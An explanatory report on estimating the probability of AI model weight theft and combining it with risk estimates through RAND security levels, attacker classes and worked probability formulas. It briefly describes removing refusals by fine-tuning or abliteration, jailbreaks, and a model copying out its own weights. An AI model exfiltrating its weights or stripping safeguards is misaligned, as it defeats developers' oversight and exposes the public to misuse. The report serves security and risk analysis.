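# Estimating the probability of AI model weight theft and including it in risk estimates

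## What is weight theft, and why does it change a risk estimate?

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers the model uses to calculate an output from an input such as a typed question. During training, the developer runs the model on vast quantities of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs meet a chosen objective. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

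Weight theft affects risk estimates because many of the most capable models are kept on their developers' own servers, with protections that would not apply to a stolen copy. If an estimate of the harm such a model may do assumes those protections are in place, it holds only as long as the weights aren't stolen.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either would also need the data and the research behind it. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the plan by which its calculations connect. The architecture is harder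 to guard than the weights, and an attacker may be able to infer it from them. The prices are dated, but making a model costs so much more than using one that their exact values hardly matter.

### What the developer's servers protect

In closed deployment, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Users never hold the weights and instead reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, contrasts this with open weights, which anyone may download. Several safeguards work only in closed deployment.

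The developer can choose its customers. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners because both models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer can also run filters, which are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block any that are dangerous. Finally, it can keep logs and search them for patterns that no single request would reveal.

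Theft also removes the developer's power to withdraw or repair the stolen copy. According to a column in India's Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, the US Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. After negotiations, Fable 5 returned with more guardrails, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to specific partners. The columnist thought the original order was unworkable, but the government at least had a company to give orders to, and the company could cut off access because the models ran on machines it controlled. A developer that finds a weakness can also replace the model for every user at once, but a thief keeps the old version.

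A stolen copy runs on somebody else's computers, so the developer's account checks, filters, logs and off switch no longer apply. The copy keeps its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but that tendency is stored in the same file as everything else the model has learnt, so the thief can edit it. NTIA notes that hostile users can remove safeguards from open models by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples, and that such customisation takes far less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions another method, "abliteration", a direct edit that removes the refusals.

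Theft leaves very little of a model's already imperfect protection against misuse. A stolen model will keep refusing requests until someone retrains it, but a group able to rob a leading AI company would probably find the retraining easier than the theft. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", which is a slight overstatement for a stolen model. Safeguards are imperfect even when the weights are secure because, as NTIA points out, users can get around some of them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own API.

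CBS News reports that Anthropic revealed that users had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. An assessor might then conclude that misuse risk is low because few customers try, the filters stop most of those who do, and monitoring catches most of the rest before they get far. All of this assumes that people use the model on Anthropic's computers. If the same people had a stolen copy, Anthropic would have no account to ban and no log to read, and the model would still contain the same biological information. The assessor's conclusion is sound only on the condition that the weights stay private.

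A conditional probability is the probability of an event given a stated condition. For example, P(harm | weights private) is the probability of harm given that a model's weights stay private. It can differ greatly from the event's unconditional probability. An insurer who knows the chance that a driver wearing a seat belt dies in a crash still knows little about drivers in general without also knowing how many don't wear one and how those drivers fare. For an AI model, let R_closed be the risk with private weights and R_stolen the risk after a theft. The overall risk depends on both, and on the theft probability p, which determines how much each counts.

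### What counts as theft

Theft probability is the chance that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of a given model's weights within a stated period. An encrypted file without its key is not usable, nor is a fragment too small to run. "Unauthorised" refers to the transfer, so an employee who may lawfully handle the weights still steals them by passing them to a foreign service. Whether the thief then does any harm is counted separately, in R_stolen.

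One awkward case is a model that copies its own weights out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of security requirements, treats this as a distinct form of insider threat. The defences against it overlap heavily with those against spies, but the cause is different, so anyone estimating p should say whether the estimate includes such escapes.

Deliberate release is different from theft. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and the loss resembles what follows a theft. But a developer chooses when to publish and can first assess the model on the assumption that its weights will be public, whereas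 it doesn't choose when a theft happens. After publication, p has no further use because, as RAND notes, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

Distillation, which causes more confusion, means training one model on the answers of another, usually a cheaper model on those of a more capable one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation since late 2024 to extract capabilities from American models. The agencies' advisory, dated 8 September 2026, alleges millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies regard distillation itself as a legitimate technique but object to the coordinated extraction, the misuse of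 accounts and the attempts to get past providers' controls.

Distillation produces a different model that imitates the original, perhaps closely, perhaps only in some skills. The original weights never move, and the developer has a chance to notice the traffic and cut it off. RAND nonetheless includes "theft, copying, or mimicry" in its scope and lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, so anyone who takes a probability from similar work should check which events it counts. If the agencies are right, distillation of leading US models has already happened many times, so a p that included it would be close to 1 and would not show whether anybody holds the original weights. Distilled models pose enough risk to deserve a separate estimate. Model extraction, which RAND lists separately, is an attempt to reconstruct the weights themselves from a model's responses, and it would count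 as theft if it ever produced a usable copy.

The definition also excludes theft of the techniques behind a model. These may help a rival build its own model, but they don't give it a finished one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to such techniques, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

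The likelihood of a theft depends on who attempts it and how well the weights are protected. RAND defined a scale for each. The scale for attackers has five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which classify an operation by its resources. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. The figures are roughly the upper end of each class.

| Class | Who | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
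|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
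| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budgets span a factor of a million. The categories also differ in frequency. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. RAND put disgruntled employees and criminal gangs together in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

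The security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a developer's protection by the attackers it should stop. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs and consists largely of ordinary commercial security done properly. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricts even authorised staff to software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical safeguards into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use. RAND also asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

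The definitions are worded more weakly at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers and an SL4 system can likely thwart most of them, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how well anyone can defend against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign governments working in secret, so a developer whose own government wants the weights is less secure than its level suggests.

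RAND wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security community.

### What has changed since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun work on the missing pieces. It brought together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, and issued the preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The aim is for leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

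Its central idea is a network with no outside connection. Within it, the machines that need direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and run only tested and cryptographically signed code. The last defence is a physical cap on outgoing data, which slows theft because weights are large. At a hypothetical cap of one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte would take about three months. The cap would also force large legitimate transfers between enclaves onto encrypted physical media, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

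Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attack. Nobody knows whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. The draft is also meant mainly for a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A model that the public pays to use over the internet cannot be protected by keeping it on a network with no internet connection.

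RAND has since revised its position for one narrow use. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the lower level, SL3, into 262 specific controls that a developer could introduce within six to twelve months. Both reports describe designs and plans, and the SL5 team is still prototyping mock data centres with AI companies, according to a staff profile at the research training programme MATS.

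Attackers have also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen adversaries with few resources. R&D World reports that Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws across about 50 partner organisations that the software's makers had not known about, and that it wrote working exploits on its own. In 2024, RAND treated a large stock of such flaws as something only states had, and gave it as one reason for requiring four layers of security at SL4. Attackers with a budget of $10,000 may now have abilities that were once limited to attackers one or two classes higher. Defenders have the same tools, and Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, so the net effect is uncertain. But a claim to have reached SL3 provides less assurance if the attackers in OC3 have improved since RAND described them.

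These levels are described with words like "likely" and "most", which do not give an annual probability. A developer at SL3 could face one OC4 operation in a decade or several in a year. A common starting point for estimating the probability is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of comparable cases. For example, an insurer who knows only a house's street begins with the share of houses there that were burgled last year, and then adjusts for the locks. For weight theft, it is hard to choose the comparable cases. Companies with valuable secrets provide many cases, but their relevance is doubtful, while frontier AI developers are more relevant but have a short history. Any count of published cases will also tend to be too low. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of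 had never become public.

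## How is a theft probability combined with the two risk estimates?

Over any stated period, either somebody steals a model's weights or nobody does. The overall risk that the model contributes to some harm is therefore the probability that a theft and the harm both occur, plus the probability that the harm occurs without a theft.

Each part is a product. The probability that a theft and harm both happen is the probability of theft, p, times the probability of harm given a theft, R_stolen. The probability of harm without a theft is (1 − p) times R_closed. Together they give:

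R = (1 − p) × R_closed + p × R_stolen

This applies the law of total probability, and the result is a weighted average of the two risks. Theft and harm need not be independent, since R_stolen is already the probability of harm given theft.

Both steps are routine in fault tree analysis, which engineers use to calculate a system's probability of failure from the failure rates of its parts. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) sets out the general rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chains conditional risks similarly. According to its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Level 1 analysis estimates how often accidents damage a reactor's core, and a Level 2 analysis estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity. Weight theft resembles core damage in that it may not harm the public directly but can lead to much worse harm.

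Take an invented model and a stated harm, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with the model's help. Suppose that R_closed is 0.1% a year, that R_open is 1% a year and stands in for R_stolen, and that p is 10% a year. None of these figures is an estimate for a real model. Then:

R = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.19%

In 10,000 such years, there would be 9 harms in the 9,000 years without a theft and 10 in the 1,000 years with one. An assessor who ignored theft would expect 10 harms in total instead of 19. The formula can also be written as R = R_closed + p × (R_stolen − R_closed), where the second term is the risk that theft adds, here 0.09 percentage points.

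The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for using the risk from open weights as a stand-in for the risk from stolen weights. It predicts that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. The two risks can still differ a good deal, depending on who steals the weights.

### What the terms must have in common

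The sum is meaningful only if every term refers to the same harm, model and period. This is easy to get wrong when the terms come from different studies.

The weighted sum works for either probabilities or expected losses, but both risk estimates must use the same units. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), for example, calculates expected loss by multiplying how often attackers start a sequence of events, how likely they are to complete it, and how much harm results. For cyberattacks, the result is in dollars per year, so it can't be combined with a probability.

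The two risk estimates must also count harm by the same groups of people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep misuse risk low. The calculation covers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, on the premise that the assistant could raise the risk above the limit only through them. A group that can steal model weights from a leading AI company is unlikely to consist of novices. If R_stolen includes attacks by states and criminal gangs, R_closed must include the harm those groups could do with the model through the developer's service.

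The two risk estimates may also use different baselines. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if the developer deployed no assistant, which leaves the marginal risk, or the risk the assistant adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that assessors should judge openness by marginal risk. The formula works with either total or marginal risk. If B is the risk without the model, then (1 − p) × (R_closed − B) + p × (R_stolen − B) equals R − B. But if an assessor subtracts B from only one of the estimates, the result is neither the total risk nor the marginal risk.

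An R_open taken from a model that is already public may not fit the model being assessed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The open model could have stood in for the closed one on that skill at that time, but the score doesn't show that it could do so for cyberattacks or for the next closed model.

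The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) estimates harm from four factors: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability the model provides, and society's resilience. These factors help check which differences between R_closed and R_stolen are legitimate. A theft immediately changes the deployment environment and may change the source of the threat. It does not immediately change capability or resilience, although the thief may later train the model further. If the two estimates assume different levels of resilience, part of the gap between them is not due to theft.

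R_stolen also includes the risk from the original model, because the developer usually goes on selling access to it after a theft. If the 1% in the example covered only the stolen copy, and the two risks were independent, R_stolen would be 1 − (0.999 × 0.99), or 1.099%. The total risk would rise from 0.19% to 0.20%, which is hardly worth correcting. The correction would matter much more if the original service were already risky and the copy added little risk.

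### The first year

The 0.19% figure is too high for the first year. The 1% is the risk over a full year after the weights are stolen, so it applies in full only if the theft happens on 1 January. If the theft happens in October, the lower risk applies for the first nine months.

Suppose that the theft rate λ is constant, so that a first theft is no more likely on one day than on another, as long as none has happened yet. The probability that a theft has happened by time t, in years, is then 1 − exp(−λt). With p at 10% over one year, exp(−λ) = 0.9, so λ = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 thefts a year. The expected share of the year that falls after a theft is the average of 1 − exp(−λt) between t = 0 and t = 1. Integrating gives:

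expected share = 1 − (1 − exp(−λ)) / λ = 1 − 0.1 / 0.1054 ≈ 5.1%

The model therefore spends an expected 94.9% of the year at the lower risk and 5.1% at the higher one:

R in the first year = 0.949 × 0.1% + 0.051 × 1% ≈ 0.146%

This weighting treats risk as building up evenly through the year, which is accurate enough when the risks are this small. The share is close to half of p because on average about half the year remains after a theft. Health economists use the same shortcut when patients move between health states. *Cost-Effectiveness of Recombinant Versus Live-Attenuated Herpes Zoster Vaccination in China* applies a "half-cycle correction", which counts half of each cycle toward the old state and half toward the new. In the example, this would give a share of 5% and a total of 0.145%.

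The law of total probability still holds. The mistake was to use a full-year figure for R_stolen. If a theft happens at an unknown point in the year, the risk is 0.1% a year before it and 1% a year after it, which averages about 0.56%. With that value for R_stolen, the two-term formula also gives 0.146%.

Even this may be too high, because a thief needs time to set up computers, remove the safeguards and prepare an attack. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice would need at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm and might need months. If three months passed between the theft and the rise in risk, the share of the first year at the higher risk would fall to 2.9% and the total to 0.126%.

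### Later years

Jahanian derives the same expression for the expected share of time that a component is broken without anyone noticing. In that setting, an inspection eventually finds the fault, engineers repair the component, and the measurement of elapsed time restarts. An inspection cannot undo a weight theft, because the developer cannot recall the thief's copy.

Clymer and colleagues show that risk depends heavily on whether the developer can intervene. In one of their simulations, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. The developer has promised to act within one month, restricting access if necessary, so it can bring the risk down in time. After a theft, restricting access to the developer's own service would not stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

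The share of each year spent at the higher risk therefore grows over time. In year n it is 1 − 0.949 × 0.9^(n − 1). The results for the invented example are below.

| Year | Chance of a theft by the end of the year | Expected share of the year after a theft | Risk in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.1% | 0.146% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.6% | 0.231% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 23.1% | 0.308% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 37.7% | 0.440% |
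| 10 | 65.1% | 63.2% | 0.669% |

The simple figure of 0.19% per year overstates the risk in the first year and understates it in every later year. Over two years the errors almost cancel, since the corrected risks add up to 0.377% and the simple figure gives 0.38%. Over five years, the corrected risks add up to 1.50%, but the simple figure gives only 0.95%.

The table assumes that R_stolen stays at 1%. R_stolen might fall as defences improve or as better public models make the stolen copy obsolete, so the figure for the tenth year is very uncertain. If the developer retired the model after two years and destroyed every copy it held, the probability of a theft would stop rising at 19%, but any copy already stolen would still exist.

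When a developer repeats its assessment each year, every estimate after the first should start with some probability that the weights have already been stolen. Reusing the first-year figure would mean assuming that nobody has them yet, which the developer may not know. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, but a careful thief might leave no trace.

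### Who ends up with the copy

The two-term formula uses the same risk for every theft, and setting that risk to R_open assumes that every thief publishes the weights online. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason not to publish them. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state published it or sold access to it. For example, the developer could train the model beforehand to react to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on the suspect copy.

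The law of total probability allows any number of outcomes, as long as exactly one of them happens. If outcome i has probability p_i and the risk given that outcome is R_i, then:

R = p_1 × R_1 + p_2 × R_2 + … + p_n × R_n

The probabilities must add up to 100%. The next table splits the invented 10% theft probability according to what happens to the weights, again using full-year risks.

| Outcome | Probability | Risk given the outcome | Contribution |
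|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| A state keeps the copy secret | 8% | 0.2% | 0.016% |
| A criminal group holds the copy | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| The weights become public | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.120% |

The average risk given a theft is now 0.3% instead of 1%, because in four out of five thefts the copy ends up with a state that keeps it to itself. With p still at 10%, the total falls from 0.19% to 0.12%, and the risk added by theft falls from 0.09 percentage points to 0.02. With the timing correction as well, the first-year total is about 0.11%.

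The two-term version also didn't show how much risk each kind of theft adds. Compared with a year without theft, the state outcome adds 0.008 percentage points, the criminal outcome 0.0075 and publication 0.0045. The criminal and publication outcomes make up only a fifth of the thefts but 60% of the added risk. A security programme that prevented only those two would therefore remove more than half of the added risk, but it would look like a poor investment if judged by p alone, because p would fall only from 10% to 8%.

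These proportions depend on the type of harm. The invented figures fit an attack that most governments have little interest in carrying out. For mass surveillance, or sabotage of another country's power grid, the state outcome might have the highest risk in the table, and the two-term formula with R_open could then underestimate the risk.

Keeping the outcomes separate takes care because a stolen copy can change hands. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that thieves might sell a model to other states for $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth much if open models were only a couple of months behind. One workable rule is to classify each theft by the widest access it leads to before the period ends. If a state steals a copy in March and leaks it in June, the copy counts as public, but the risk estimate should account for the months when it was still secret.

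### Common errors

The simplest error is to mix periods. Suppose that a panel of experts gives a 27.1% chance of theft within three years, and an assessor puts that figure into the formula beside the annual risks. The result is 0.344%, nearly twice the correct 0.19%. To convert a probability p over T years into one over t years, the assessor should use:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

The annual probability here is 1 − 0.729^(1/3), or 10%. Dividing the three-year probability by three would give 9.0%, and the gap between the two methods widens as the probabilities grow. Medical researchers often need the same conversion. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries* uses it to compare studies of tooth decay that cover different lengths of time, and warns that it assumes a constant underlying rate. That assumption is less likely to hold for weight theft, because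 attackers and defences can both change a great deal in three years.

A less obvious error is to count theft twice. Murray and colleagues advise modellers to leave out any step that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier step. In the two-term formula, the repetition usually occurs in R_closed. Suppose an expert estimates the model's overall risk, including the risk from theft, at 0.19%. An assessor who uses this figure as R_closed will get 0.9 × 0.19% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.271%.

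The remedy is to check what the estimate assumes. Clymer and colleagues explicitly include the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, and support it by judging that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. An estimate based on this claim leaves out theft, so it can serve as R_closed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes a similar assumption about measures to control an AI system that might work against its developer, and names weight theft as a major way the assumption could fail.

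An estimate that leaves out theft can also be unsuitable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, calculates expected annual losses when attackers have unrestricted access to the most capable AI, so it omits the safeguards that make R_closed lower than R_stolen. If an assessor used this figure for both R_closed and R_stolen, the total would not depend on p, and security would seem to have no effect on risk.

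The opposite mistake is to multiply by p twice, which understates the risk from theft. In the example, the probability that a theft happens and leads to harm is 0.1% a year. An assessor who sees this described as "the risk from stolen weights" might enter it as R_stolen. The formula would then give 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.1%, as if theft added no risk. R_stolen must be the probability of harm given that a theft has happened.

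Assessors may confuse the chance that one attempt succeeds with the chance of a theft in a year. Murray and colleagues separate the two by estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k. *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that an attacker recovers a stored secret over many rounds. If s is 2%, the annual theft probability is 9.6% with five attempts a year and 63.6% with fifty, both far above 2%.

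Independence is a strong assumption, however, because every attempt faces much the same defences. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the developer has overlooked a serious weakness, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success if so and no chance otherwise. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, and five attempts give 8.2%, not far from the earlier result. But fifty attempts give only about 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the developer has no such weakness.

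## How dangerous is a stolen model compared with a published one?

A developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one, which is a reason to use R_open for R_stolen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists five properties of weights that anyone may download, and a copy that a thief keeps secret has all of them except wider access to the model.

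How much wider access matters depends on the type of harm. Mass-casualty attacks by individuals are rare partly because few people are both able and willing to carry them out, and publishing a capable model increases the number who are able. Espionage and sabotage depend more on money, organisation and patience, which anyone who can steal a model from a leading AI company probably already has.

### How the thief changes the risk

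*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It multiplies the number of people at each level of education by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would fail to stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. In one scenario, AI coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning, nobody adds mitigations, and an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

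A thief who keeps the model secret adds almost nobody to that pool, but thieves are not a random sample of graduates. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of spreading widely, so the extra 0.85 percentage points of risk correspond to about a 4% annual chance of one more attack. A single group with a stolen copy would therefore add as much risk as all the newly capable strangers if it had that same chance of making and releasing a virus. This comparison is rough because it treats Righetti's central figures as exact, and his 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%.

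For most thieves, 4% is far too high. A ransomware gang wants money, and causing an epidemic wouldn't earn it any. But a group that stole the model specifically to make a weapon could easily exceed 4%, and then R_open would be too low. Criminals are also more dangerous than the average downloader when the harm is fraud or extortion, because they already have victims in mind and ways to collect payment, and one gang can run many copies of the model against many targets at once.

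States usually already have skills, laboratories, money and time. A stolen model adds little to a weapon that a state can already build, but it could add a lot to work that is short of skilled people, such as finding flaws in foreign software or sifting through intercepted messages. Less wealthy states might gain more. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state may also want an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, and an R_open that covers only misuse by the public would leave this out.

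Running a model that takes up terabytes requires a cluster of specialised chips, which major states have. Criminals can rent chips under false names or break into other people's machines, though probably not on the developer's scale, and each rental gives someone a chance to notice them. Many people use large open models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. Reputable hosts would probably refuse to run a stolen model, so one that leaked might reach fewer people than a published one.

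People know that a published model exists, and anyone can test it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American governments' AI institutes tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and found that its safeguards did not block work on software exploits. Defenders can use results like these to plan, but after a secret theft they may keep preparing for attackers with much weaker tools. The developer still has the original and can work out what the thief could do with it, but it has no reason to warn anyone if it doesn't know about the theft.

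A stolen model may spread beyond the original thief. The thief might sell it, an employee might leak it, or another spy might steal it from a server with worse security than the developer's. Each new holder moves R_stolen closer to R_open, and no holder can reverse the spread. A state has good reasons to prevent leaks, since a leak would end its exclusive access. Criminals have weaker reasons, especially once they have made their money. Ideological thieves may intend to publish the model from the start.

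Of the possible kinds of theft, a public leak is closest to an open release, but it could be more dangerous. A developer that plans to publish a model can prepare it for use without filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this, including removing dangerous material from the training data, making the model resist later tampering, and releasing it in stages. One data-filtering method took less than 1% of the computing used for the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents. A developer that relies on filters around its model has less reason to take these steps, so a leaked model may hold more dangerous knowledge than a comparable model whose developer chose to publish it. The thief might even obtain an internal testing version trained to answer every request, which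 would have no refusals to remove.

The table shows how each difference moves the risk compared with an open release of the same model.

| Difference | State keeps the copy | Criminal group keeps the copy | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Very few, which lowers risk | Few, which lowers risk | Potentially anyone, so little change |
| Aims | Raise the risk of espionage and sabotage; lower that of terrorism | Raise the risk of fraud and extortion; usually lower that of mass killing | As mixed as the public's |
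| Computing power | Ample, which raises risk | Rented or stolen, which limits the scale | Hosts may refuse the model, which lowers risk slightly |
| Defenders' knowledge | Possibly none, which raises risk | Possibly none until an attack, which raises risk | Immediate, but with no time to prepare |
| Further spread | Unlikely, but possible through a sale or second theft | More likely | Has already happened |

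For a mass-casualty attack by individuals, the number of people who hold the model probably matters more than all the other factors, and R_open overstates the risk from most thefts. For espionage or sabotage by a state, the other rows may matter more, so an assessor who uses the several-outcome formula needs a separate set of risks for each harm.

### Calculating the risk while the weights stay private

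The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues is one way to estimate R_closed. It calculates how much harm an AI assistant adds each year through a chosen route, based on how long an attacker would have to work and how many attackers would work that long. Its inputs come from three sources.

Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage from a successful attempt (D), the probability density of the time attackers are willing to spend, f(t), and the chance of success after time t without an AI assistant, p_none(t). Tests of the model's dangerous abilities give the same chance with an unsafeguarded assistant, p_pre(t), and the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day (Q). Tests of the safeguards give the time an attacker needs to get r harmful requests past them, E(r).

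To measure E(r), the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. The team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded assistant's answer). The developer then plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent. Constant account bans would slow the test down, so red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate team determines the size of this penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

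The calculation starts with the existing risk if nobody deploys the assistant:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, short and long. (Clymer and colleagues print p_pre here, which seems to be a slip, because their text describes a world without the assistant.) Replacing p_none with p_pre gives the risk from an unsafeguarded assistant. To find the risk with safeguards, the developer stretches the timeline:

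p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests of an unsafeguarded assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time the attacker needs for the same chance of success. Putting p_post into the integral gives the risk with safeguards, and subtracting R_none from that risk gives the uplift, which is the model's final output.

Some invented inputs reproduce the figures of the running example. Attackers make 0.5 attempts a year. With an unsafeguarded assistant, an attempt has no chance of success before day 60 and a 10% chance from then on. At five requests a day, 60 days of work takes 300 requests, and getting 300 requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days. One attempt in five lasts at least 60 days, but only one in fifty lasts 150. Counting successes instead of damage, the annual risks are:

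without safeguards: 0.5 × 20% × 10% = 1%

with safeguards: 0.5 × 2% × 10% = 0.1%

If one attempt in a hundred would last long enough to have the same 10% chance without an assistant, the existing risk is 0.05%, and the uplift from the safeguarded assistant is 0.05 percentage points.

The safeguards cut the risk tenfold here only because few attackers persist for 150 days. If one attempt in ten lasted that long, R_closed would be 0.5% and a leak would add much less risk. Theft therefore matters most for developers with the best safeguards. A developer that halves R_closed by improving its filters makes its service safer but also increases the risk that a theft would add.

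The unsafeguarded figure can serve as R_open, with two reservations. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but a well-known leak might lead to more attempts. They also assume that attackers would make the same requests in the same order as with the unsafeguarded assistant, but someone with the weights can train the model further for the task.

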